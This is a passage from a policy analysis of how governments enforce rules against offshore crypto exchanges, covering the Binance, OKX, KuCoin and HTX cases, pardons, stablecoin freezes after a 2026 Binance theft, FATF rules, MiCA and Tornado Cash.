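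OKX pleaded guilty to the same offence a month later and paid about $505 million. Its official policy had excluded Americans since 2017, but its staff sought them as customers, and one employee advised a prospective customer to enter a random country on the form. Prosecutors did not charge any executives. OKX agreed to keep an outside compliance consultant until February 2027. In April 2025, two months after the plea, it opened a licensed exchange for Americans with an office in San Jose, California.

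So one exchange left the market and the other entered it lawfully, and either outcome satisfies a market-access rule. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because by April 2025 the American government had become much friendlier to crypto.

These penalties need to be compared with what the firms earned from breaking the law. If a firm gains G from serving Americans unlawfully and faces a total penalty of F if caught, evasion is less profitable on average than leaving the US market when the probability of being caught exceeds G/F.

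| Exchange | Gain from American customers (G) | Total penalty (F) | Break-even probability (G/F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | $1.6 billion (profit) | $4.32 billion | 37% |
| KuCoin | $184.5 million (fees) | $297 million | 62% |
| OKX | $420 million (forfeited proceeds) | $505 million | 83% |

An exchange in OKX's position that cared only about money would have had reason to leave only if it thought its chance of being caught was above about five in six. The table is rough. Its last two percentages are too high because fees are not profit, and the Binance figure leaves out customers elsewhere who came because Americans were trading there. The table also leaves out the benefit of using the money for years before paying. Still, most of what KuCoin and OKX paid was money they should never have had, and having to return a gain does not deter a firm that expects to keep it most of the time.

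### When the identity checks arrived

Exchanges introduced customer identification, the best-documented change, before they were fined, which suggests that the fines did not cause it. BitMEX announced its checks a year after the press first reported a CFTC inquiry, and before any charge. Binance began requiring identification in August 2021, more than two years before its guilty plea, but let unverified customers keep trading until May 2022. KuCoin introduced checks in the summer of 2023, after learning of a federal investigation, and prosecutors complained that it applied them only to new customers.

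Exchanges most likely responded to the prospect of prosecution, which fits Lancieri and colleagues' claim that firms anticipate a government's next move. Binance had ten months to study the indictment of BitMEX's founders before it changed its own rules. But it also had reasons to identify its customers that were unrelated to American prosecutors. Several regulators, including Britain's, issued public warnings about Binance in the summer of 2021, and more countries were writing FATF's standards into law. Nobody has separated the effect of these pressures from that of the American prosecutions.

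### What the monitors have found

A monitor is an outside firm that a company pays to inspect it and report to the government. In theory, this solves the problem that only Binance could check its earlier promises. According to a letter from Casten and Meeks, two members of Congress, the consultancy FRA was to monitor Binance for three years on behalf of the Department of Justice, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell for five years on behalf of the Treasury, with a suspended fine of $150 million if Binance failed to comply. The Treasury said at the time that the monitor would give it access to Binance's "books, records, and systems" (quoted in Blockworks' *Yellen*).

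Iran has been the main test. On September 14, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan asked a court for $61 million in stablecoins held in ten wallets. They allege that two Chinese companies used Binance accounts to move the proceeds of sanctioned Iranian oil, as part of a network of wallets that handled more than $1.5 billion (Daodu 2026, *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again*). Binance is not a defendant and denies wrongdoing. Reports emerged a week later that the same office was investigating whether Binance's staff had known about the trades.

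Binance says the new system worked. It says it traced about $126 million from its platform through several intermediate wallets to wallets linked to Iran, found no account trading directly with an Iranian entity, and removed one of the two Chinese companies in January 2026. It now has more than 1,500 compliance staff. Before the plea, it had never filed a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, so being able to produce a figure like the $126 million is a change.

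In a less flattering account, which multiple outlets reported (Fortune, 2026), Binance fired internal investigators who had warned top executives that more than $1 billion was flowing to Iran-linked wallets. Binance says the dismissals were unrelated to the findings. The $126 million figure is not comparable with the earlier $898 million, because the earlier figure counts direct trades between Americans and Iranians and the new one counts money that reached Iran after several transfers. Detecting more illicit money can also make a firm look worse even as it improves.

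The monitors could say which account is closer to the truth, but their reports are confidential. In April 2026 Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the Justice Department whether the scope of the monitor's work had changed and what stage it had reached. *Letter from Sen Blumenthal to Acting AG Todd Blanche* (Blumenthal, 2026) sets a deadline of April 29. He sent FinCEN a similar request. By May the Treasury was asking Binance for staff interviews and records, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Says Treasury Sent Letter Over Monitorship of Exchange* (2026). The company replied that it was committed to cooperating with the monitor.

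### HTX leaves the United Kingdom

Britain's case against HTX, an exchange formerly called Huobi, is useful because it involved no guilty plea, prison sentence or announced fine. In October 2023 the UK extended its rules on financial advertising to crypto, so a firm needs authorisation, or an authorised firm's approval, to promote crypto services to British consumers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which enforces the rules, issued a warning about HTX that month, but HTX kept advertising. CMS's *Global cryptoexchange sued by UK regulator for breaching financial promotions rules* reports, from FCA figures, that HTX was the sixth-most accessed provider of its kind in the country.

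The FCA took two years to find somebody to sue. HTX belonged on paper to a company in Panama, and the law firm Burness Paull writes that despite lengthy correspondence the FCA learned almost nothing about who ran it. The FCA used a technique that victims of crypto fraud had developed since 2019 and sued "persons unknown", described by what they do. Its claim of October 2025 named the Panamanian company along with HTX's unidentified controllers, operators and promoters. Freeths' *Crypto promotions under fire* explains that the claim also covered anyone who might take control before the end of October 2028. In February 2026 the High Court let the FCA serve the papers abroad and by unconventional means.

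Some lawyers doubted that a judgment would achieve much. Solicitors Journal's *FCA v HTX* observed that it was hard to see how the FCA would enforce one if the operators stayed unidentified or ignored the English court. The compliance-news service Vixio reported that the FCA had also asked social media companies to hide HTX's accounts from British users and sought to have its apps removed from the Google and Apple stores. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argued that a judgment would strengthen the FCA's position with these companies, which cannot ignore a British court as easily as an exchange in Panama can.

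HTX settled the FCA's lawsuit in October 2026 by undertaking in the High Court not to knowingly promote its services unlawfully to UK consumers (FCA, 2026). The undertakings run until October 2031, according to *HTX Exited the U.K. After Settling the FCA's Case* (2026). The FCA says that HTX no longer accepts deposits or new accounts from people in the UK. HTX admitted no wrongdoing and said that it had arranged its departure well before the settlement. That may be true, but the lawsuit could still have prompted the departure.

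The extent of HTX's exit from Britain remains uncertain. The undertakings cover advertising, not every trade with a British customer, and they bind HTX only where it acts knowingly. Binance showed that a firm can deliberately avoid learning much about where its users live. Nobody outside HTX has published a count of its British users before and after the exit.

### Which instruments have evidence behind them

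The Binance deal brought a fine, a founder's conviction, two monitors and exclusion from the market on the same day, so no one can say how much effect each had. Comparing the five exchanges helps a little, but five is a small sample, and governments chose these firms partly because they were large enough to justify the effort.

Every case depended on jurisdiction based on where an exchange's customers were, but that jurisdiction had little effect until someone enforced it. BitMEX took American customers for years after the CFTC had declared bitcoin a commodity, and HTX advertised for at least part of the three years in which British law clearly forbade it.

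Public warnings have the poorest record of changing exchanges' behavior. HTX ignored one, and BitMEX responded to the CFTC's 2015 orders by announcing a withdrawal that it didn't carry out. Warnings may still protect the customers who read them.

There is better evidence that personal criminal liability works, at least for changing who runs a company. The founders of BitMEX and KuCoin left their posts, and so did Zhao, who flew to Seattle to plead guilty even though he lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. He presumably came because his company had so much to lose otherwise. It is harder to show that fear of prison changes what a company does. OKX reformed enough to get American licences although none of its executives faced charges, and the sentences in the other cases were light.

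HTX is the one fairly clear example of exclusion from a market, which was both the regulator's main aim and the main result. Exclusion works best when the government can reach the app stores and other firms through which customers arrive. For KuCoin and Binance, the evidence of exclusion is mostly the text of their agreements, since neither the government nor the firms have published data on the American customers who remain.

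Binance built a large compliance department while it had two monitors, but it may have let Iranian oil money through during the same period. This is weak evidence that monitoring prevents violations, and somewhat better evidence that it makes a firm keep records that investigators can use later.

None of the cases shows the effect of a fine alone. OKX comes closest, but the prospect of lawful American business may have mattered more than the $505 million. The break-even figures suggest that fines as large as those in 2025 would deter an exchange only if it thought it would probably be caught, or if it feared something besides the fine.

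### Pardons, dropped cases and idle monitors

In March 2025 President Donald Trump pardoned BitMEX, its three founders and Dwyer, two months after the judge fined the company $100 million. He pardoned Zhao in October. By then Binance had helped develop a stablecoin with World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the president's relatives, as Blockworks' *Binance in talks with DOJ to end compliance monitor* reports.

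The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped its lawsuits against the American exchange Coinbase in February 2025 and against Binance in May. These reversals should be considered separately from the pardons of BitMEX's founders and Zhao, who had admitted their offences in court. The SEC's cases depended largely on whether particular tokens count as securities. Judges had disagreed on that question, and a new administration could reasonably disagree with its predecessor.

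In April 2025, Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, told prosecutors in a memo to stop pursuing exchanges for their users' actions or for unwitting violations of regulations. He also disbanded the National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team, whose deputy director had helped prosecute Binance.

Monitoring loosened as well. The Justice Department paused its corporate monitorships during an informal review in 2025, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune, and ended some early, including those at a NatWest subsidiary and the shipbuilder Austal USA. Binance was in talks that September to end its own. Accounts differ on the outcome. The data site CryptoRank described FinCEN's monitor as the only one still active, whereas Daodu, writing a year after those talks, says the Justice Department's monitor is in place until May 2027. Both could be right if the department suspended the monitorship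 without formally cancelling it. Blumenthal presumably asked because of this uncertainty.

American policy in late 2026 is mixed. The department that eased off in 2025 is now investigating Binance over Iran. FintecDaily's *币安遭美国审查是否违反和解协议 或面临巨额罚款* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report of October 9, says the department is also reviewing whether Binance has kept to the 2023 settlement, and that the inquiry may end without charges. In November, Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported, FinCEN withdrew a six-year-old proposal to collect identifying information on more cross-border transfers and to cover crypto transfers.

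Congress has been arguing over the Clarity Act, a bill to put crypto under one national legal framework. *Law enforcement, banks warn of money laundering gaps* (Medina, 2026) reported in June that groups representing police chiefs, sheriffs and prosecutors feared the bill's exemptions for some decentralised services. Coinbase's director of US policy replied that there is no such loophole. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 but will still face a president who has championed the industry. *The Anti-Corruption Agenda Must Address Cryptocurrency's Role* (McKenzie, 2026), an opinion piece co-written with Michael Feinberg, urges them to put crypto reform at the top of their agenda.

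### When one country supplies the deterrent

A pardon doesn't undo all of the punishment. Before the pardons, Zhao had served his four months in prison, Binance had paid billions of dollars, and BitMEX's founders had spent years as defendants. But for a firm deciding today whether to break a rule, the penalty that matters is the one it expects to bear after any clemency.

In the earlier model, with C = 20, M = 5 and a penalty of 300, evasion beat compliance only when the chance of punishment was below 5 per cent. If the firm expects a friendlier government to cancel half the penalty, F is effectively 150 and the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. A weaker enforcement agency also lowers p. With a higher threshold and a lower p, a change of administration can make evasion more profitable than compliance without any change in the law.

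Besides concealment and lobbying, an exchange can spend money on winning favor with the president, who can grant pardons, and this may well be cheaper than either. Whether Binance's dealings with World Liberty Financial influenced Zhao's pardon is disputed, but other firms can see that the pardon followed the dealings and may conclude that such dealings help.

Firms should take only limited comfort from this, since a later government can be harsher too. In 2024 Congress doubled the time limit for prosecuting sanctions offences to ten years, so prosecutors under a president elected in 2028 or 2032 could bring charges over a trade that breaks those sanctions in 2026. This gives a company reason to comply throughout a lenient period if it plans to exist that long, but not if it plans to make its money in three years.

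The deeper problem is that for most of this history other countries left enforcement to the United States. Many could have brought a case against Binance for serving their residents unlawfully, but few had the customers, the control over dollar payments and the investigators to impose a serious penalty. When the United States relaxed enforcement, no other government had a comparable case ready. A small counterexample is the FCA's claim against HTX, which it filed in the same month that Trump pardoned Zhao and pursued until HTX left a year later. If several countries with large markets each enforce their own rules, a pardon from one does not protect a firm from the others.

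### Binance under Abu Dhabi supervision

The largest change in Binance's behaviour since the plea may be that it now has a fixed base, after years of claiming to have no headquarters. In December 2025, it obtained licences for its global platform from the Financial Services Regulatory Authority (FSRA), which supervises Abu Dhabi's international financial centre. In January 2026, three separate companies took over the exchange, the custody and clearing of customers' assets, and the brokerage. FTX had combined similar functions, with disastrous results.

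This could be enforcement working as intended, since a conviction increases a company's need for a respectable regulator. Binance could equally have chosen, once again, the jurisdiction that suited it. Abu Dhabi has courted the industry, and MGX, an investment firm backed by its government, put $2 billion into Binance in March 2025, so the state that supervises the exchange also has money in it. That gives Abu Dhabi a reason to avoid measures that would wreck the company, though it doesn't prove that the supervision is lax.

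A severe test came within ten months, on October 29, 2026, when attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in the largest crypto theft on record. American authorities attributed it to North Korea, which denies involvement. According to the company's own investigation, summarised in The News International's *Binance faces top regulator review over governance after $6.3B heist* (2026), the intrusion started in June, when the attackers used fake job interviews and a compromised AI coding tool to get into an engineer's laptop. From there they reached the internal service that authorises transfers out of Binance's wallets.

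The FSRA responded the next day, saying that its priorities were to protect clients and keep markets orderly (Ata, 2026, *FSRA confirms close engagement with Binance following security breach*). Binance temporarily suspended withdrawals. It then claimed to have replenished $6 billion of the stolen funds, while customers withdrew $5 billion (Popowicz, 2026, *UAE regulator working with Binance after crypto heist*). Unlike FTX in 2022, Binance could meet withdrawals on that scale. Token issuers froze part of the stolen funds.

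By December the FSRA had opened a formal review of Binance's governance, its outsourcing and how it divides assets between online and offline wallets. The review covers how Binance approves and supervises outside vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Abu Dhabi FSRA Reviews Binance Controls After $6.34B Hack* (2026). Wai Lum Kwok, a senior FSRA official, called the theft a "very serious event" and said the authority had not formally found that outsourcing caused it.

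In 2019 no regulator would have been clearly responsible for asking these questions, and customers would have relied on whatever Binance chose to tell them. The FSRA can ask them, and it can attach conditions to a licence that Binance worked hard to get. But it approved Binance less than a year before this review of the company's controls, so a harsh verdict would reflect on its own judgement. The American monitors are little help here because they look for money laundering and sanctions breaches, not weak wallet security. If the FSRA finds serious failings, it will have to decide how hard to press a company that could move its registration elsewhere, as it has before.

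## Banks, stablecoin issuers and common international rules

Prosecuting an offshore exchange takes years, and a later government can undo part of the result. Governments have therefore also pressured easier-to-reach companies that exchanges and their customers need, above all banks and stablecoin issuers. These companies can cut off an exchange or a thief within hours, often before any court has ruled.

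### Banks

Most customers deposit ordinary money at an exchange and eventually withdraw it, and both transfers require a bank or payment company. Within weeks of the FCA's 2021 warning about Binance, Barclays and Santander stopped their British customers from sending money to the exchange. Their restrictions may have helped push Binance into the identity checks it introduced that August, and they made the warning more effective than the FCA's later warning about HTX seems to have been.

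Banks can give a firm reason to comply even if no regulator ever fines it. In the earlier model, a firm that faces no risk of punishment (p = 0) earns 95 by evading and 80 by complying. If banks serve only compliant firms, and losing its accounts costs an evader more than 15 in revenue, complying earns more. This works only if the bank knows whom it is serving, and BitMEX misled its bank about that.

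The threat of losing bank accounts also depends on compliant firms keeping theirs. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India told banks to stop serving anyone who dealt in cryptocurrencies, however carefully they identified their customers. Zebpay, one of the country's largest exchanges, closed its Indian trading that September. Other exchanges matched buyers with sellers, who paid each other from personal accounts in transfers that looked ordinary to banks. India's Supreme Court struck down the order as disproportionate in March 2020. Nigeria's central bank issued a similar order in 2021. Trading there shifted to the same person-to-person payments, and the bank withdrew the order in December 2023.

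Pressure on banks can also escape review. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, wrote privately to banks asking them to pause crypto business. An exchange that lost its account as a result had no decision to appeal, and the public saw the letters only after a lawsuit. Governments could create the same problem by informally pressuring cloud firms to turn away customers who rent AI chips.

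Stablecoins made banks less useful as a control point, because a trader can hold dollars as tokens and move them between exchanges for months without using a bank account. But each of these tokens has an issuer, which could serve as another control point.

### How an issuer freezes tokens

A smart contract records how many stablecoin tokens each address holds. The large issuers built a blacklist into their contracts, which lets them freeze the tokens at any address they add to it. The holder still has the private key, the secret number that normally authorises a payment, but can't use it to move those tokens. Bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, have no issuer and no blacklist.

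Governments can put pressure on stablecoin issuers through the assets that back their tokens. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, moved its headquarters to El Salvador in 2025 but keeps most of its reserves in US government debt. The Financial Stability Board's *Thematic Review on FSB Global Regulatory Framework for Crypto-asset Activities* (2025) compares the size of issuers' reserves with the holdings of foreign governments and large money market funds. An issuer can move its office out of US jurisdiction much more easily than it can move those reserves. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, also requires issuers, including foreign issuers that want American customers, to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze tokens.

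### The Binance theft

The theft from Binance in October 2026 tested this power on a large sum. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives a timeline from the crypto-tracing company TRM Labs. Tether froze $971 million in the attacker's main wallet 37 minutes after the main sweep of funds, and its freezes came to about $1.77 billion in all. Circle, the issuer of USDC, froze $823 million three minutes after Tether's first freeze. Ripple and World Liberty Financial froze smaller amounts of their own dollar tokens about an hour later.

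Binance and three tracing companies have published totals for the amounts stolen and frozen. The theft estimates differ because each company values the stolen tokens differently. The frozen totals also depend on when each company counted.

| Who counted | Stolen | Frozen or seized | Date of the frozen count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance | $6.34 billion | $2.54 billion | October 29 |
| TRM Labs | $6.36 billion | $2.7 billion | October 30 |
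| Chainalysis | $6.4 billion | $2.8 billion | October 30 |
| Elliptic | $6.43 billion | $2.85 billion | November 20 |

Later accounts support the early figures. The fullest is Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026), which reports Elliptic's November count. On December 1, Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026) put the amount recovered or frozen at roughly $2.86 billion. Companies and network administrators therefore stopped about 45 per cent of the stolen value, nearly all of it in the first few hours.

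TRM estimated that the attacker still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether, which no issuer can freeze. In November, Elliptic put the stolen funds still at addresses linked to the theft at $2.35 billion. Ether had lost about a quarter of its value between the two estimates, so they should differ by more than this. The two companies may have counted different coins or used prices from different dates. The $2.4 billion also excludes some tokens that are just as hard to freeze, including $296 million of stolen XRP. Ripple could freeze its dollar token but not XRP, an older token associated with the company.

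Companies froze only about 3 per cent of the money stolen from the exchange Bybit in 2025, a theft that American authorities also attributed to North Korea. Novaknown attributes the difference to what the thieves took. Almost all of Bybit's loss was in ether, while Binance's wallets held billions in stablecoins. Thieves who know this can choose a target that holds fewer stablecoins.

### What the attacker paid to escape

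The attacker knew that issuers could freeze stablecoins. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes how the attacker moved $500 million of stablecoins into a wallet used only for swapping them into something safer. In nearly 20 minutes, that wallet swapped $325 million of stablecoins for about $285 million of ether, a loss of $40 million, or 12 per cent. Ten minutes later, the attacker sent the other $175 million to a series of intermediate wallets, where issuers froze it.

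*Binance's $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab newsletter, 2026) calls this loss the price of moving value beyond an issuer's reach. It adds that the discount also reflects the size of the trade, the hurry and the risk of dealing with such a seller. But the issuers' power caused the hurry and some of the risk. Only the part due to size would have arisen in an honest sale, and nobody has separated it from the rest.

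The 12 per cent discount is a poor measure of how much avoiding a freeze was worth to the attacker. If q is the chance of a freeze, keeping the stablecoins is worth $325 million × (1 − q) on average, while swapping them yields $285 million. Swapping is better whenever q exceeds about 12 per cent. An attacker who thought a freeze was 90 per cent likely would have accepted anything above $32.5 million. The discount was low because professional traders competed to fill the orders, and the attacker would probably have accepted a much larger one.

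The issuers' power to freeze funds was weak as a tax on theft, since 88 cents of each dollar got through. It mattered mainly because the attacker could sell only so fast. At about $16 million a minute, swapping the $2.85 billion that was eventually frozen would have taken nearly three hours, and Tether and Circle needed about 40 minutes to freeze it. Each extra minute before the freeze was worth more to the attacker than any likely improvement in the price.

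Lending services offered other ways to escape a freeze. The attacker deposited $60 million of USDT with Aave, a lending service that runs on smart contracts, and borrowed about 19,760 ether against it, worth roughly $46 million that night. An attacker who never repays such a loan has in effect sold the stablecoins at a 23 per cent discount. Another $300 million of USDT went into JustLend, a similar service, and had not been frozen when TRM made its count. Lending pools mix deposits from many people, so an issuer that blacklists a whole pool also freezes other depositors' money.

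Unlike a dollar token, ether also exposes its holder to a fall in its dollar price. Three weeks after the $325 million swap, the ether from it was worth about $215 million, based on the price of about $1,760 implied by Elliptic's November figures. By then the attacker had lost more from the fall in ether's price than from the discount.

The traders on the other side of the swaps received stolen tokens within minutes of the theft. TRM argues that checking addresses in real time could have warned them, but crypto research regulation lab notes that it is unclear whether they had any legal duty to refuse the tokens. Requiring these checks would leave the attacker with fewer buyers and a worse price, but only if most large traders were in countries that had adopted the rule.

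### Getting the money back

Freezing stolen tokens keeps the thief from moving them but doesn't return the money to the victim. According to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), Tether can destroy the tokens at a frozen address and issue new ones to the rightful owner, and it has returned about $1.2 billion in past cases. Circle's contract has no automatic way to do this. Halvorsen (2026), in *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain*, reports that some issuers and exchanges need a court order before they can release frozen funds. This caution makes sense because a company that gives $800 million to the wrong claimant might have to pay it again.

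Binance went to the courts of Abu Dhabi's financial centre, where it is licensed. On November 18 it announced a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion, which is a limit and not the amount located. Because nobody has identified the thieves by name, the court allowed Binance to serve notice through the blockchain to about 26,000 wallet addresses, a list that grows as the money moves. CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026) reports that the court also told 18 firms, including Circle, to keep the stolen tokens frozen. On December 1 a judge approved a six-week deadline for holders of stolen funds to hand them over, and allowed Binance to seek enforcement in Singapore.

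The sums returned so far appear small. As of November 22, Binance had not disclosed how much it had received. The clearest sign of a return came on December 1, when an administrator transferred $27.8 million of World Liberty Financial's frozen stablecoin to a wallet labelled as Binance's. EconoTimes' *Administrator Moves $27.82 Million in Frozen USD1 to Binance-Tagged Wallet* (2026) could not link the transfer to the court's order and described control of the balance as unresolved.

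Binance is also using blockchain notices for the stolen bitcoin, according to Thompson's *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (2026). A notice can't stop bitcoin from moving, but it makes it harder for an exchange or broker that later accepts the coins to claim it didn't know they were stolen. That matters because the thieves still have to turn the coins into money. In mid-November they moved 488,000 ether, mostly to new addresses, and sent some of the bitcoin they had bought through services that mix many users' payments to hide their origin. The Bybit thieves laundered their ether in ten days but took months to turn the proceeds into cash, according to Elliptic figures in EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026). Ari Redbord of TRM said further recovery depends on finding the money at exchanges in time for authorities to secure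 it (EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026)).

The power to freeze also harms people who stole nothing. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, points out that some of the frozen wallets did not belong to the hackers. Private companies, including the Trump-linked World Liberty Financial, made these decisions weeks before the Abu Dhabi order. Few people object to freezing money stolen for North Korea, but the same power would work equally well against a dissident or a business rival. Freezing is useful because it is fast, and that speed leaves no time for a hearing.

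### The travel rule

Thieves and sanctioned traders will look for an exchange or broker in a country with few checks, so freezing funds or checking identities in one country is less effective if other countries don't do the same. FATF has tried to make the checks apply wherever the money goes. In 2019 it extended the travel rule, which banks already applied to wire transfers, to crypto.

When a customer of one exchange sends tokens to a customer of another, the sending exchange must collect the sender's name, account or wallet address, and another identifier such as a postal address or identity number. It passes these to the receiving exchange with the recipient's name and wallet address. Both exchanges can then check the names against sanctions lists and hold or report a suspicious transfer. The data goes through a separate private channel to keep names and home addresses off the public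 ledger. Countries may require less information for transfers below 1,000 dollars or euros.

The travel rule works properly only if both the sending and receiving countries have it. An exchange can't send identity data to a counterpart that has no system for receiving it, so it must either refuse the transfer or make it without the data. In FATF's June 2025 update, 85 of 117 jurisdictions, or 73 per cent, had passed travel-rule laws. If transfers were spread evenly over every pair of those 117 jurisdictions, about 53 per cent would have the rule at both ends. The true share is probably higher, because most of the big markets have the law.

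Passing a law is also easier than implementing it. By April 2025, FATF had assessed 138 jurisdictions against its wider crypto standard and rated 40 of them largely compliant, up from 32 a year earlier. Even where countries enforce the travel rule well, a customer can withdraw tokens to a wallet that no company runs, which leaves no receiving firm to identify the recipient.

### Grey-listing

Although FATF cannot fine a country, it can put one with serious weaknesses on its grey list, a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, until the country completes agreed reforms. Foreign banks then tend to check the country's customers more closely or stop dealing with them. An IMF working paper by Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP on average. Listing therefore gives a government a reason to tighten its rules even if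 its crypto firms would prefer looser ones.

FATF's list is a blunt tool for policing crypto. FATF has 40 recommendations, and crypto falls mainly under one. In the last round of evaluations, a country that scored poorly on that recommendation but well on the others did not qualify for review, so an otherwise careful financial centre could neglect crypto with little risk of being listed.

Listing doesn't necessarily put off crypto firms either. FATF grey-listed the United Arab Emirates in March 2022, and that same month Bybit announced that it would move its headquarters to Dubai, which had just created its own crypto regulator. The country left the list in February 2024 after carrying out its reforms. Grey-listing may well have improved its controls on money laundering, as intended, but it did not stop crypto firms from gathering there.

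### Slow progress on common rules

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, provides the main international framework for risks other than money laundering, such as risks to customers and the financial system. It published recommendations on crypto-assets and on stablecoins in 2023, and in October 2025 it reviewed how far countries had implemented them by that August.

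| Stage reached | Crypto-asset framework | Stablecoin framework |
|---|---|---|
| None in place | 6 | 11 |
| Partial rules | 3 | 3 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
| Proposed but not final | 4 | 4 |
| Final | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 29 |

The totals differ because the review includes the United States in the stablecoin column but not in the column for general crypto rules. The second total therefore omits the country that had prosecuted the largest offshore exchanges.

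The stages measure progress in writing rules and are a poor guide to how strict a country is. China and Saudi Arabia appear under "none in place" because they prohibit crypto activities. The Bahamas, where FTX was based when it collapsed, counts as finished in both columns, although it has rewritten its law since the collapse. The Financial Stability Board says that few of the finished frameworks fully match its recommendations and that supervision and enforcement lag behind the rules. It warns that this unevenness creates opportunities for regulatory arbitrage.

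The review also found that cooperation between countries was fragmented and insufficient, for several reasons. Responsibility is often split among authorities within one country, so a foreign regulator may need to approach a central bank, a securities regulator and an anti-money-laundering agency to get complete information about one exchange. Countries define crypto-assets differently, so a token that is a security in one country may fall outside the securities regulator's powers in another. Secrecy and privacy laws can also prevent authorities from sharing information.

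Existing agreements are also designed mostly for investigations and licence applications. They let an authority ask a foreign counterpart about a suspected offence, but they seldom cover routine supervision, such as finding out how much customers of a foreign exchange have borrowed, which a regulator would want to know before a collapse. The FSB attributes part of this weakness to many countries still writing their rules, so some of it may fade. Split responsibilities and secrecy laws are likely to last longer.

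### Passporting and Malta

The EU has gone much further by adopting a single set of rules for its members, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), which has applied in full since December 2024. A company licensed in one member state can serve customers in all the others after notifying its home regulator, a right known as passporting. Firms therefore can't gain much by choosing a member state for its laws, but they can still apply for a license where the regulator is more lenient.

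The incentives favour granting licences, because the home country gets the fees, jobs and tax, while losses from a bad licence fall on customers across the EU. Malta has about one in 800 of the EU's residents, so if customers were spread evenly, it would bear roughly that share of the losses caused by a firm it should have turned away.

Malta had courted crypto companies since 2018, when it passed one of Europe's first crypto licensing laws. It spent a year on FATF's grey list from June 2021 for failings that were not limited to crypto. It began issuing licences quickly under MiCA. OKX received one in January 2025, a month before it pleaded guilty in New York. In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, published a review of how Malta had licensed one company, which it did not name. ESMA was satisfied with the Maltese regulator's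 staffing and expertise. But it found the regulator had granted the licence while material issues were unresolved, and rated that part of the regulator's work as only partially meeting expectations.

One licence is too little evidence to call Malta lax in general. Malta may also have acted quickly because its early law had given its officials years of experience with crypto firms, while many regulators elsewhere were starting from nothing. But in September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise the biggest crypto firms directly, and the head of the French regulator said that France might refuse to recognise some passports. Malta's regulator replied that central supervision would add a layer of bureaucracy.

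In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that ESMA supervise all crypto service providers, a change that required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. A central supervisor would have no reason to favor one country in attracting firms. But it would have to acquire the knowledge national regulators already have, and if it were too lenient, there would be no stricter national regulator left to object. For general-purpose AI models, the EU centralized enforcement under the Commission from the start.

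MiCA also leaves a gap for foreign companies. A company outside the EU may serve a European who approaches it entirely on their own initiative, provided it has not advertised to them. The exemption keeps foreign firms from breaking the law by accident, but a regulator may find it hard to prove who approached whom.

Tether chose not to seek authorisation under MiCA, objecting to the requirement to keep a large share of its reserves in bank deposits. Exchanges, including Binance, stopped offering USDT trading to European customers by the end of March 2025. The strict rule worked as written, but the EU lost some influence over the issuer that froze the most money in the Binance theft.

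### Singapore's rule for firms that serve only foreigners

Some firms were covered by neither location rules nor market-access rules. If country A licenses only firms that serve people in A, and country B licenses only firms established in B, a firm based in A that serves only customers in B needs no licence from either. Until 2025, a crypto company with an office in Singapore but no customers there could be in this position.

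Since June 30, 2025, a company that provides crypto services from Singapore only to customers abroad has needed a licence, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore has said it will generally not grant. The authority reasoned that it could not properly supervise business that takes place elsewhere, and that money laundering in that business would damage Singapore's reputation. It allowed no transition period. Offenders face fines of up to 250,000 Singapore dollars and up to three years in prison. Companies already licensed to serve customers in Singapore may also continue to serve customers abroad.

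Malta's licence lets a firm serve 26 other countries, whereas Singapore will almost never license a firm that serves only foreign customers. The cheapest way for such a firm to comply is to move its office abroad. The move protects Singapore's reputation immediately, but it helps the firm's foreign customers only if the next host country has a similar rule or their own governments can enforce a market-access rule.

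## Tornado Cash and enforcement against software without an operator

Licences, freezing orders and the travel rule all need a company to carry them out. Tornado Cash, a privacy tool on the Ethereum blockchain, has no company behind its core program and nobody who can switch it off. The US Treasury sanctioned it anyway in August 2022. The cases that followed tested what a government can do about software without an operator and how it can fairly treat the developers.

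### How the pools work

Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can follow that person's money. Tornado Cash hides the link between sender and receiver. It is a set of smart contracts, each of which pools deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 or 100 ether. A depositor keeps a secret and can later use it to withdraw the same amount to a new address. The contract can check that the secret is valid without revealing which deposit it belongs to.

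A pool's privacy depends on how many people have deposited into it. If 1,000 people have each put in 1 ether, an observer who sees one withdrawal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing whose it is. If only one person has made a deposit, the observer knows whose it is. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the innocent example of friends secretly collecting money for a surprise party. Thieves use the pools for the same privacy. After hackers working for North Korea stole more than $600 million from the blockchain project Ronin in early 2022, they sent stolen tokens through Tornado Cash.

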